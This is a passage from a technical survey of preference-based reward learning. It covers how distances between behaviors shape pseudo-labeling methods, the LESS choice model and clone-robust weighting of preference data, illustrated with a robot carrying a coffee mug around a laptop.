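If the learner instead sets the new action's similarity to the other two at 0.3, the prediction falls to 0.4, which is off by 0.4. If it makes an equally large mistake about the two rated actions, setting their similarity to 0.2, the prediction is 1.0, which is off by 0.2. Wynn and colleagues find that, in general, mistakes about how new behaviors relate to known ones hurt predictions more than mistakes about how known behaviors relate to each other.

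They also ran experiments in which a program learned people's ratings of 50 described actions, using similarity scores from people or language models. Programs whose similarity scores were closer to people's learned faster, chose fewer harmful actions while learning, and generalized better. This held for ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness. These results support using human similarity judgments, but a distance measure that matches people on average may still differ greatly from any one person's judgments.

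A more detailed embedding doesn't resolve disagreements if everyone has to share one reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first, which can happen even if each person has a consistent ranking. If an embedding merges the first and third responses, the reward must predict an even split between them, although two-thirds of people prefer the third. Separating all three responses avoids that error, but no single reward can fit the resulting cycle, because each response would have to score higher than itself.

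Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's avoidable loss into loss from merging and loss from disagreement. As the embedding becomes more detailed, the loss from merging shrinks and the loss from disagreement tends to grow. In experiments on ratings of jokes and sushi, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

The increase in loss in that last result probably comes from how the models were trained, not from the added detail itself. If a larger embedding contains everything in the smaller one, a reward model can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data can't rise. In the three-response example, the best single reward predicts 50% for every pair with either embedding, but the detailed embedding is still more useful because only it allows a separate reward for each person.

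Even one person may need different distances for different goals. Amin and colleagues point out that molding clay is similar to a paintbrush if the goal is to pack art supplies, but not if the goal is to set aside painting supplies. Their method, GIFT, has a language model infer the goal from demonstrations and then match each new object to one from training or mark it as irrelevant. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT worked better than fixed visual or language similarity.

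*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which lets people change the features directly. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is optimal, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve people who corrected a simulated robot arm rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performance and for understanding their intent, although the researchers had assigned their preferences.

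Both methods replace a fixed distance with a language model's common sense about what belongs together. The FLEX paper acknowledges that this works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. An owner's wish to have an espresso right next to the laptop may be one such preference.

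## Spreading preference labels to unlabeled behavior

Designers can also use a distance to create training data. Recordings of a robot contain thousands of pairs of segments that nobody has compared, and an algorithm can guess how a person would have compared them. These guesses, called pseudo-labels, train the reward model in the same way as human answers. Because they take almost no effort to produce, they can outnumber the human answers by thousands to one. Some methods derive pseudo-labels from the reward model's own predictions, while others use a distance that the designer chose before training.

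### Labels from the model's own confidence

*SURF* uses the reward model's predictions as labels. At each training step, it draws a batch of pairs that people have compared and a batch four times as large that they haven't. For each unlabeled pair, the reward model computes how likely a person is to prefer each segment. If the higher probability exceeds a threshold, SURF labels the segment with that probability as preferred. Otherwise it skips the pair. The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% confidence requires a gap of about 4.6 between the two segments' total rewards, and 99.9% requires about 6.9.

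These pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the person wants. Once a model that sums a score for each cell has learned that the owner prefers trip C to trip A, it already predicts that the owner prefers D to B. Training on its own predictions only makes its predictions about unlabeled behavior more confident. Still, adding pseudo-labels clearly improved on PEBBLE, the algorithm that SURF extends, in a test on a simulated walking robot with 100 labels. Cropping the segments improved the results further. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. A program supplied the comparisons.

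A model that relies on the wrong feature may confidently give new pairs the wrong labels, and training on these pseudo-labels makes it more confident in its mistake. Luu and colleagues tested SURF with only 10 labeled pairs. On recordings of a walking robot, the pseudo-labels raised the score from 32.4 to 64.9, but on recordings of a hopping robot they lowered it from 36.5 to 9.3.

*PerSPL* (2026) trains in rounds, starting with human labels alone. After each round it replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random weights, so an early mistake can't persist in the weights but can return through the new pseudo-labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, labeling individual responses good or bad based on whether their reward exceeds a threshold. The paper's theoretical guarantee applies once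 the model can separate good responses from bad ones by a sufficient margin.

### Labels from optimal transport

Luu and colleagues instead take pseudo-labels from a distance that doesn't depend on the reward model. Their method, Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), first renders each segment as a short video and converts the video into a vector using S3D, a network trained on a large collection of clips of everyday human activities. VOTP uses S3D without further training.

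VOTP then computes the distance between each labeled segment's vector and each unlabeled segment's vector. With 10 labeled pairs and one unlabeled pair, these distances form a matrix with 20 rows and 2 columns. Each labeled segment carries 1/20 of the total weight, each unlabeled segment must receive half, and optimal transport looks for the plan that moves the weight the shortest average distance. As in the imitation studies, the solver adds a term that favors spreading the weight over several matches.

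Let μ(i, u) be the weight that the plan moves from labeled segment i to unlabeled segment u. Let R(i, j) be 1 if the person preferred j to i, −1 if the person preferred i to j, and 0 if they were tied or nobody compared them. The preference score for an unlabeled pair u and v is

S(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j) · [μ(i, u) · μ(j, v) − μ(i, v) · μ(j, u)].

A positive score means v resembles the preferred segments and u resembles the rejected ones. VOTP divides the score by its largest possible value, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and discards the pair if the result is too close to zero.

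When VOTP handles one unlabeled pair at a time, as it did in the main experiments, the normalized score simplifies to an average over the labeled pairs without ties. Each labeled pair contributes the share of its preferred segment's weight that goes to v minus the share of its rejected segment's weight that goes to v. If seven labeled pairs point entirely toward v and three entirely toward u, the score is 0.4. Luu and colleagues tuned the threshold for each task, using 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and 0.35 to 0.45 for manipulation.

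Finally, the reward model trains on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together. It scores every step in the recordings, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from those scores.

### Transport on the mug trips

Suppose the owner has compared only A and C, and preferred C. The robot has also recorded B and D. A and C each carry half the weight, and B and D each receive half. With dynamic time warping (DTW), which ignores waiting, the costs are:

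| | B: over the laptop, late | D: around the laptop, late |
|---|---|---|
| A: over the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| C: around the laptop | 1 | 0 |

The cheapest plan moves all of A's weight to B and all of C's weight to D. Since the owner preferred C, R(A, C) is 1 and R(C, A) is −1, and the score is

S(B, D) = 1 · (½ · ½ − 0 · 0) − 1 · (0 · 0 − ½ · ½) = ½.

With one labeled pair, the largest possible score is also ½. The normalized score is therefore 1, and D gets the label "preferred to B".

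The step-by-step distance, which compares the same moments, is 4 for A and B, 4.41 for A and D, 4.41 for C and B, and 4.83 for C and D. Matching A with B and C with D gives a total distance of 6 + 2√2, or about 8.83, and so does matching A with D and C with B. The spreading term therefore puts a quarter of the weight in each cell. The score is 0, so the owner's answer does not spread. Without the spreading term, the label would depend on which of the two tied matchings the solver returned.

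The strength of the spreading term, ε, also matters when one matching is only slightly cheaper. With one labeled and one unlabeled pair, the normalized score is

tanh(Δ / 4ε),

where Δ is the difference between the two matchings' summed distances. For DTW, Δ is 2, and with ε = 0.1 the score is nearly 1. Suppose instead that the cost between two trips is their own optimal transport distance, which ignores the order of the cells. Then Δ is only 0.08 and the score is 0.19. That would just pass the lowest threshold in the locomotion experiments but fail every threshold in the manipulation experiments. Like a kernel's bandwidth, ε therefore influences how far a label spreads.

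An unlabeled behavior can get a high score even if it is far from every behavior a person has judged. Adding 100 to every distance in the table would leave the plan and the score unchanged, because the plan must assign all the weight and depends only on the differences between distances. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, a label has almost no influence on behaviors that far away.

### What VOTP achieved with ten labels

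Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four datasets of hopping and walking robots and on four tasks with a robot arm. They used 10 labeled pairs per dataset and drew 10,000 unlabeled pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for manipulation. A program supplied the labels for all but one dataset. Locomotion scores are scaled so that 100 is roughly expert level, and manipulation scores are success rates in percent.

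| Source of the reward | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| Correct labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1 |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| LiRE (combines comparisons into rankings) | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| SURF | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 10 labels, no pseudo-labels | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| Every reward set to zero | 50.4 | 51.4 |

The last row averages results from a control test in the paper's appendix. An offline algorithm tends to stay close to the recorded behavior, so it can succeed fairly often without any reward. In manipulation, the reward model trained on 10 labels did worse than no reward, so more than half of VOTP's gain there came from undoing the harm that model caused. Compared with a reward of zero, VOTP added about 16 points in manipulation and 42 in locomotion.

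The pseudo-labels agreed with the true reward on 90% to 99% of pairs in six of the seven datasets that Luu and colleagues checked. In the seventh, where the arm sweeps a puck into a hole, they agreed on only 67%. VOTP's success rate on that task was 57.6%, close to the 59.0% achieved with correct labels. The label errors thus did less damage than one would expect from how many there were, although a reward of zero already achieved 46.6%.

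The choice of embedding affected the results more than the choice of distance formula. Video networks generally did better than image networks that encode frames separately, especially on walking and door opening. Luu and colleagues attribute this to the video networks' ability to represent motion. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance lowered the average over six datasets only from 71.3 to 70.7.

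They also tested three simpler ways of spreading labels in the same embedding. The first copied the label of the most similar labeled pair, and the second averaged the labels of all pairs, weighted by similarity. Both did clearly worse than transport. The third compared each new segment with the average preferred segment and the average rejected segment. It did worse than copying from the nearest pair, probably because averaging removed details that distinguish one pair from another.

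When people supplied the labels, the average score over seven datasets fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but the score on one set of walking recordings fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Luu and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm with a human teacher. Given 5 labels, the arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 trials with pseudo-labels and 5 of 10 without them. Given 10 labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 trials with pseudo-labels and 5 of 10 without them. These trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The reward model trained without pseudo-labels gave high rewards to part of a failed attempt, which suggests why pseudo-labels helped.

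The researchers warn that any bias in the video network may carry over to the reward and then to the policy, and they advise careful evaluation before using such policies where safety is critical. They tested changes in lighting, textures and background video, and average success stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without the changes. The network should ignore all of these changes, so the tests don't show whether it detects small differences that people care about, such as whether a cup is full.

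### Carrying labels over to another task

VOTP spreads labels within one task. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, transfer them to a new task for which nobody has given any preferences. The states of two tasks may not be comparable, so PEARL compares only distances within each task. Let d₁(i, i′) be the distance between two trajectories of the old task and d₂(j, j′) the distance between two of the new one. PEARL looks for the plan T that minimizes

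Σ |d₁(i, i′) − d₂(j, j′)|² · T(i, j) · T(i′, j′),

where the sum runs over all combinations of i, i′, j and j′. This quantity is called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Trajectories that are far apart in the old task should match trajectories that are far apart in the new one. Each new pair then receives a weighted sum of the old labels, where the weight of an old pair is the product of its two matches.

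With only two trajectories per task, this method can't transfer a preference. If A and C came from one task and B and D from another, each task would have just one distance between trajectories. Matching A with B would then fit exactly as well as matching A with D. Larger sets of trajectories provide more distances to compare, but the same ambiguity can remain.

In tests on the Meta-World benchmark, Liu and colleagues took two trajectories from a good policy and two from a random one in the old task. They sorted the new task's trajectories into two clusters and drew two from each. PEARL then mostly has to match one cluster to the good policy and the other to the random one, and much of the evidence for this is how spread out each cluster is. The match will tend to be right if good behavior is more uniform than bad behavior in both tasks. If the arm in the new task succeeds in many ways but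 always fails by getting stuck in the same place, PEARL may match the clusters the wrong way around and reverse the preferences between them.

Across ten pairs of tasks, an average of 74.9% of the transferred labels were correct, with a range of 63% to 87%. Policies trained on them succeeded in 78.1% of trials, compared with 83.8% for policies trained on 100 to 1,000 correct labels from the new task. Part of that result came from using a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, so it can represent uncertainty about possibly wrong labels. With an ordinary reward model, the success rate was 71.2%.

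Liu and colleagues also tried transferring labels by directly comparing trajectories from the two tasks. On the eight task pairs that allowed this, success averaged 38.1%, compared with 84.0% for PEARL, so comparing distances within tasks clearly helped here. But PEARL's labels became less accurate as tasks became less alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between label accuracy and the distance between two tasks in a learned embedding.

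Results also varied widely between runs. When PEARL transferred labels from pressing a button to closing a door and trained an ordinary reward model, success averaged 59.6% with a standard deviation of 49.1 over five runs, so some runs must have mostly succeeded and others mostly failed. Liu and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in reinforcement learning and the absence of labels for the new task. Matching that was sometimes reversed could also explain it.

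### Using similarity as the reward

A learner can also use similarity to preferred behavior directly as the reward, without producing pseudo-labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) takes this approach. It puts the preferred trajectory from every labeled pair in one set and the rejected trajectory in another. A first network turns each trajectory into a vector. SARA then randomly divides each set in half, and a second network summarizes each half in a single vector. Training pulls together summaries from the same set and pushes apart summaries from different sets. The halves change in every pass through the data, so the networks have to learn what most of the preferred trajectories share.

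After training, SARA summarizes all the preferred trajectories in one fixed vector z\*. The reward at time t is

r(t) = cos(z(t), z\*),

where z(t) is the vector for the agent's trajectory up to that time and cos is cosine similarity.

The aim is to tolerate careless labels. Rajaram and colleagues took preference datasets for six simulated tasks, flipped a random share of the labels, and compared SARA with three other methods. Preference Transformer is a Bradley-Terry reward model built on a transformer network. The version with filtering ignores the labels that fit the model worst during training. DPPO trains a policy from preferences without using a reward model to supply rewards. These are the average scores over the six tasks:

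| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | With filtering | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA's advantage is small when the labels are good and grows to about 10 points over Preference Transformer when 20% or 40% of the labels are flipped. Its rewards also correlated better with the true rewards on all six tasks. But on recordings of a hopping robot with unflipped labels, Preference Transformer scored higher, 89.6 against 80.5, even though its rewards correlated at −0.09 with the true ones. A high score on such recordings is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the right reward.

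SARA is robust because it discounts trajectories that have little in common with most preferred ones. In one dataset with human labels, some trajectories that people had labeled as preferred earned little true reward. SARA placed them far from z\*, so they had little influence on SARA's reward. This helps if the labels were mistakes, but a genuine preference that applies only occasionally can be discounted in the same way. If the owner usually wants the mug kept away from the laptop, the few espresso trips that pass close to it may also end up far from z\*. Rajaram and colleagues suggest giving each kind of preferred behavior its own category, but they have not tested this.

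Splitting the pairs also loses information. A trip that the owner preferred only because the alternative was a spill goes into the same set as an excellent trip.

*TraPO* (2025) uses a similar idea to train language models to reason. It tracks how the model's estimated success rate on each unlabeled question changes during training. It accepts a question's pseudo-labels if this record has a high enough cosine similarity to the average record of trusted questions. Accepted records then join the average, so early mistakes can affect which pseudo-labels are accepted later.

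### Weighting steps by a demonstration

The methods above decide which trajectory is better. Distance can also help a learner work out which steps made it better. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a demonstration for this purpose. For each step of a labeled segment, their method, called search-based preference weighting (SPW), finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration. If d(t) is the distance to that match, the weight of step t is

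w(t) = exp(−d(t)/τ) / Σₛ exp(−d(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over all steps s of the segment. The segment's total reward in the Bradley-Terry model becomes Σ w(t) · r(t) instead of the plain sum. A small temperature τ concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the demonstration. A very large one weights all steps equally and brings back the standard model. In the tests, τ = 0.7 worked best.

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight robot-arm tasks, using one demonstration and 100 or 200 preference labels. With 100 labels, SPW succeeded in 62.1% of trials on average, compared with 45.2% for the same reward model without weights. With 200 labels, SPW succeeded in 68.7%, the unweighted model in 42.5%, and LiRE, the ranking method in the VOTP comparison, in 56.1%. When people provided the 200 labels, SPW succeeded in 56.4% of trials at closing a box and 70.0% at sweeping an object into a hole,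 compared with 19.2% and 39.2% for Preference Transformer.

The preferences were still essential. A method that rewarded only similarity to the demonstration succeeded in less than 2% of trials at closing a box, opening a drawer and pulling a lever. With 100 preference labels, SPW reached 46.8%, 99.2% and 98.4% on those tasks.

However, steps that resemble the demonstration get more weight, and a behavior may be rejected because of a step that doesn't. Suppose C is the demonstration, the owner has preferred C to A, and we leave actions out. Every cell in A also appears in C except the laptop's cell, which is at distance 1 from the nearest cell in C. With τ = 0.7, that step gets only 4.6% of A's weight, and each of the other five gets 19.1%. In C, every step gets 16.7%.

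If the model stores a separate score for each cell, the first training step raises the score of the cell beside the laptop in proportion to 0.167. It lowers the scores of the laptop's cell and the goal cell in proportion to 0.046 and 0.048. The goal cell's score falls, although both trips end there, because the two steps at the goal have more weight in A than in C. The standard model would raise the score of the cell beside the laptop, lower the score of the laptop's cell by the same amount, and leave the other scores unchanged. SPW therefore seems better suited to tasks that depend on reaching a key state, such as a closed box, than to tasks that depend on avoiding one.

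### Why a wrong distance is worse than careless labeling

Suppose that in the earlier example of VOTP's transport plan, the mug was red on trip A and white on trip C, and that on the unlabeled trips it was white on B and red on D. If color dominates the distance between videos, the optimal plan matches C with B and A with D. The normalized score is −1, so the pseudo-label is "B preferred to D". This label wrongly favors carrying coffee over the laptop, and it has the highest possible confidence, so raising the threshold can't remove it. The same error will recur for every pair in which a white mug goes over the laptop and a red one goes around it.

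Suppose instead that the mistakes are random. The owner always prefers the detour but presses the wrong button 20% of the time. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model will predict an 80% preference for the detour, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. That gap is too small, but the model still ranks every pair correctly. If color causes 20% of the pseudo-labels to be wrong, the overall accuracy is the same, but all the errors fall on pairs in which color is misleading. A model that can represent color may learn to reverse the owner's preference in those pairs, and more pseudo-labels will strengthen the mistake.

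The human labels may be too few to correct errors in the pseudo-labels. VOTP drew 50,000 unlabeled pairs for each manipulation task but had only 10 human labels. Even if the threshold removed nine in ten pseudo-labels, 500 would remain for every human label.

Systematic errors aren't always more harmful than random ones, though. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped 10% to 40% of labels according to different rules. They then trained agents with RIME, an algorithm that looks for mistaken labels by checking which ones conflict with the reward model's predictions. These are the average scores with 30% of labels wrong:

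| Which labels were wrong | Running robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 473 | 363 |
| Pairs close together in raw coordinates | 381 | 517 |
| Pairs close together in a learned embedding | 369 | 663 |
| Pairs the reward model was least sure about | 182 | 498 |

All three kinds of systematic error did more damage than random errors on the running robot, but less on the walking robot. The scores vary considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

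A further test by Li and colleagues helps explain when systematic errors are mild. A small vision-language model labeled pairs of images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of them wrong. The agent still scored −201, where zero is best, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images. If similar behaviors have similar rewards, as the smoothness condition requires, misranking two of them does little harm. But a wrong distance can reverse the labels of behaviors that differ greatly in value, such as a safe trip and one that risks a spill.

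Li and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on the running robot, and SURF often did worst. They suggest that SURF amplifies errors because it trains on the predictions of a reward model that has already learned those errors. Methods that filter out bad labels have a related weakness. RIME looks for labels that differ sharply from the reward model's predictions, but after the model has learned a systematic error, its predictions agree with the wrong labels.

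The robustness tests of SARA and PEARL don't show how well those methods handle such errors, because both tests flipped labels regardless of the behavior's features. A more direct check is to ask people about a random sample of the pseudo-labeled pairs. A hundred answers would easily reveal an error rate like the 33% in VOTP's sweeping task. But if a wrong distance affected only 1% of pairs, a sample of 100 would miss all of them 37% of the time.

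## Near-duplicate behaviors and the model of human choice

A distance between behaviors can also correct the model of how people choose. The standard model counts every option separately, even when some are very similar, so its predictions depend on how many near-copies of each behavior are available.

### Counting options instead of kinds of option

With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

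P(x) = exp R(x) / Σ_y exp R(y),

where the sum runs over all the options. Roboticists call this the Boltzmann model and use it to learn from demonstrations, treating each one as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, give an example of how this goes wrong. Two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, and the model predicts that a person goes left with probability 0.5. If there are two more equally good paths on the right that nearly copy the first, the model gives all four the same probability, and the predicted chance of going left falls to 0.25. But someone who first decides which side to take would still go left half the time.

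The error comes from Luce's axiom that adding options never changes the odds between two existing ones. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, using a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. Blavatskyy (2023) summarizes a better-known version about buses. A traveler can take a car or a blue bus, and then an identical bus, except that it is red, becomes available. The chance of taking the car should stay the same, while the chance of taking the blue bus should halve. If the traveler was equally likely to choose either at first, the car keeps 50% and each bus gets 25%. The odds of the car against the blue bus therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, whereas Luce's model keeps them at 1:1 and gives each of the three options a third.

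Near-copies are normal among trajectories. Bobu and colleagues point out that trajectories form a continuum, so every path has slight variants. A path across open floor has many more of them than a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles.

### Dividing by the density of similar trajectories

Their alternative, called LESS, builds on the attribute rule that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed to fix known problems with Luce's model. Under this rule, a person first picks an attribute and then picks one of the options that have it. If each option has a single attribute a, with desirability w(a), and n(a) options share it, then

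P(x) = [w(a) / Σ w(a′)] · 1/n(a),

where the sum runs over the attributes on offer. With "car" and "bus" as equally desirable attributes, the car gets 1/2 and each bus gets 1/2 · 1/2.

LESS takes a trajectory's whole feature vector as its attribute and exp R as the desirability. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability of one option. Since few trajectories match exactly, the last step replaces the count n(a) with a sum of similarity scores:

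P(x) ∝ exp R(x) / Σ_y s(x, y).

Here s is a kernel, and the sum includes x itself. The denominator measures how crowded the space around x is. If the three right-hand paths count as exact copies, each has a density of 3 and a weight of 1/3, while the left path has a density and weight of 1, so the predicted chance of going left stays at 0.5.

The result depends on both the distance and the bandwidth. Suppose the owner of the mug can choose among A (over the laptop), B (the same trip one step late) and C (around the laptop), and likes all three equally. The standard model gives C a 33% chance. LESS gives these figures:

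| Bandwidth h | Chance of C, dynamic time warping | Chance of C, step-by-step distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 32% |
| 1 | 37% | 28% |
| 2 | 34% | 28% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% |

Time warping puts A and B at distance 0, so with a narrow bandwidth they count as one option and split half the probability, while C gets the other half. Under the step-by-step distance, A and C are the near-copies instead, which lowers C's probability and raises B's to as much as 45%. With a very wide bandwidth, all trips count as equally similar to each other, so LESS gives the same predictions as the standard model. The predictions also match with a very narrow bandwidth, unless some trips are at distance 0 from each other.

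Bobu and colleagues automatically choose the bandwidth that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under the estimated density. Their printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks, so a usable version must omit that term. Both versions set the bandwidth based on where the sampled trajectories lie, without asking people which ones seem alike.

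### What people chose

To test the model, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path of equal length. A worse path through the obstacle served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same paths plus two more on the right.

In the second group, 41% went left. The standard model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. This differed significantly from the standard model's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from LESS's (p = 0.4). With only 37 people, though, the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 56%. People also favored one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

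The researchers set the densities by hand, at 1 for the left path and 3 for each right path. The study therefore supports the idea that people group similar paths, but it did not test the kernel or the rule for choosing its bandwidth.

### Learning too much or too little from a demonstration

The choice model also determines how much a robot learns from a demonstration. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the owner values a detour around the laptop at 2 units of reward or doesn't care. The owner then demonstrates a detour. The table shows how strongly this favors the hypothesis that the owner values the detour, if trips of the same kind count as exact copies.

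| Available trips | Standard model | LESS |
|---|---|---|
| 9 around the laptop, 1 over it | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 5 around, 5 over | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 around, 9 over | 4.5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

When there are many detours, a reward that makes one attractive makes them all attractive, so the probability of the demonstrated one barely rises. A learner using the standard model of human choice therefore learns too little from the demonstration, but it learns too much when the demonstrated detour is the only one.

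These are errors only if people choose among kinds of behavior. In a simulation with two objects on a grid, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each choice model. In both cases, inference worked better when the robot assumed the model that had produced the demonstrations. The case for LESS therefore depends on whether people behave as they did in the online study.

The researchers next had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In three tasks, participants had to keep it close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. A robot can't list every possible trajectory, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of them. The researchers tested several sample sizes, drew ten samples of each size, and measured how much the inferred preferences varied between samples. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS was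 more consistent than the standard model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference vanished with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the body task, the models differed significantly only with 1,000.

When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed, and LESS was less consistent than the standard model. Their explanation is that at least one of the 12 will usually lie in a sparse region, where it dominates the standard model's inference in every sample. The standard model's consistency isn't necessarily a good sign, because the model may be relying on a few unusual demonstrations and almost ignoring the rest. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment can't show which model was more accurate.

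### Clones in preference data

A pairwise comparison offers only two options, so near-copies can't split the vote within a question. If everyone has the same reward and answers as Bradley-Terry predicts, extra copies also do little harm across the full dataset, because the learner can recover that reward from enough answers, whichever items people compare. Copies become a problem again when people disagree and the learner has to fit one reward to everyone's answers.

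Procaccia and colleagues study this case for chatbots. They call a learning method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and the two similar responses get rewards within δ of each other. The definition assumes that the data reflect the population's true preferences, since otherwise a new response could add useful information.

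The usual method, regularized maximum likelihood, fails this test. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large rewards. If every response can have its own reward, the method ranks responses by their average win rate, the chance that a random person prefers a response to one drawn at random from the dataset. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify this ranking rule as the Borda count, a voting rule. Adding copies of a response changes what the other responses are compared with, which can change their average win rates.

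Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three responses and three groups of people. The middle columns show each group's rewards, and the last two show average win rates, counting each response as tied with itself.

| Response | 40% of people | 30% of people | 30% of people | Win rate | Win rate after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| b | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 50.0% | 53.5% |
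| c | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 47.0% | 47.8% |

Response a ranks highest at first. Response b beats c 64% of the time, but a beats c only 45% of the time, so adding an exact copy of c helps b and hurts a. Response b then ranks highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Halpern and colleagues explain that clones are likely in language-model data because a model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of wordings in a dataset depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want. A designer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

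### Weighting responses by the space around them

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose gives each response x a weight w(x), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response in the dataset. This region is called a Voronoi cell. The learner then minimizes

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x ≻ y) · log P(x ≻ y) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) · r(x)².

Here p(x ≻ y) is the share of answers that favor x over y, P(x ≻ y) is the model's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1. The dataset starts with three responses, and they then add a near-copy of the one at (1,1).

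| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| (1,0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1), the near-copy | none | 0.395 |

The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that one of them had alone, and the other weights change little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting makes the method robust to approximate clones when people's rewards meet the smoothness condition.

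But the two split the weight very unevenly, and more so as the copy moves closer. At a distance of 0.01, the original's weight is only 0.0025, so the copy has almost replaced it. This does little harm as long as people value the two responses alike.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) therefore requires nearby items to have similar weights. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) had shown that this kind of continuity can conflict with keeping a cluster's total weight fixed as its members merge. For each radius up to a limit α, the 2026 method connects all items within that radius of each other, groups those with exactly the same neighbors, and gives each group an equal share of the weight. It then averages the weights over all the radii. With α = 0.5 and all radii counting equally, the two similar responses in the square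 get 0.183 each, and the others get 0.317 each.

This method works with any pseudometric, but not with dynamic time warping, which violates the triangle inequality. Berriaud and colleagues also bound the total weight that someone can gain by adding any number of variants of one item to a dataset. The bound includes an error term of 2n²ρ/α, where n is the number of original items and ρ is the largest distance from the item to a variant. With 100 original items, this term is below 1 only if every variant lies within α/20,000 of the item, so the bound may guarantee nothing about ordinary paraphrases.

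### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the Voronoi weights on text. They had GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. The same model then simulated three types of annotator with different tastes and chose one description from each pair. To create clones, the researchers made a second dataset that added restaurants as a fourth topic, which largely duplicates food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

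A standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward when trained on the first dataset and art the highest when trained on the second. With the weights, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

The annotators' tastes follow the same pattern as the a, b and c example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c, so the theory predicts the change from romance to art. The experiment shows that this change also happens in a neural reward model when each description appears in only one comparison. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how common the problem is. It also had no human participants.

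The weights came from distances between vectors that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small computed from the descriptions. The researchers also had to define the space of possible responses, and they used a cube in the vector space, though many points in it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. Romance also ranked first when they used a second space that stayed closer to the observed vectors.

### What the remedies take for granted

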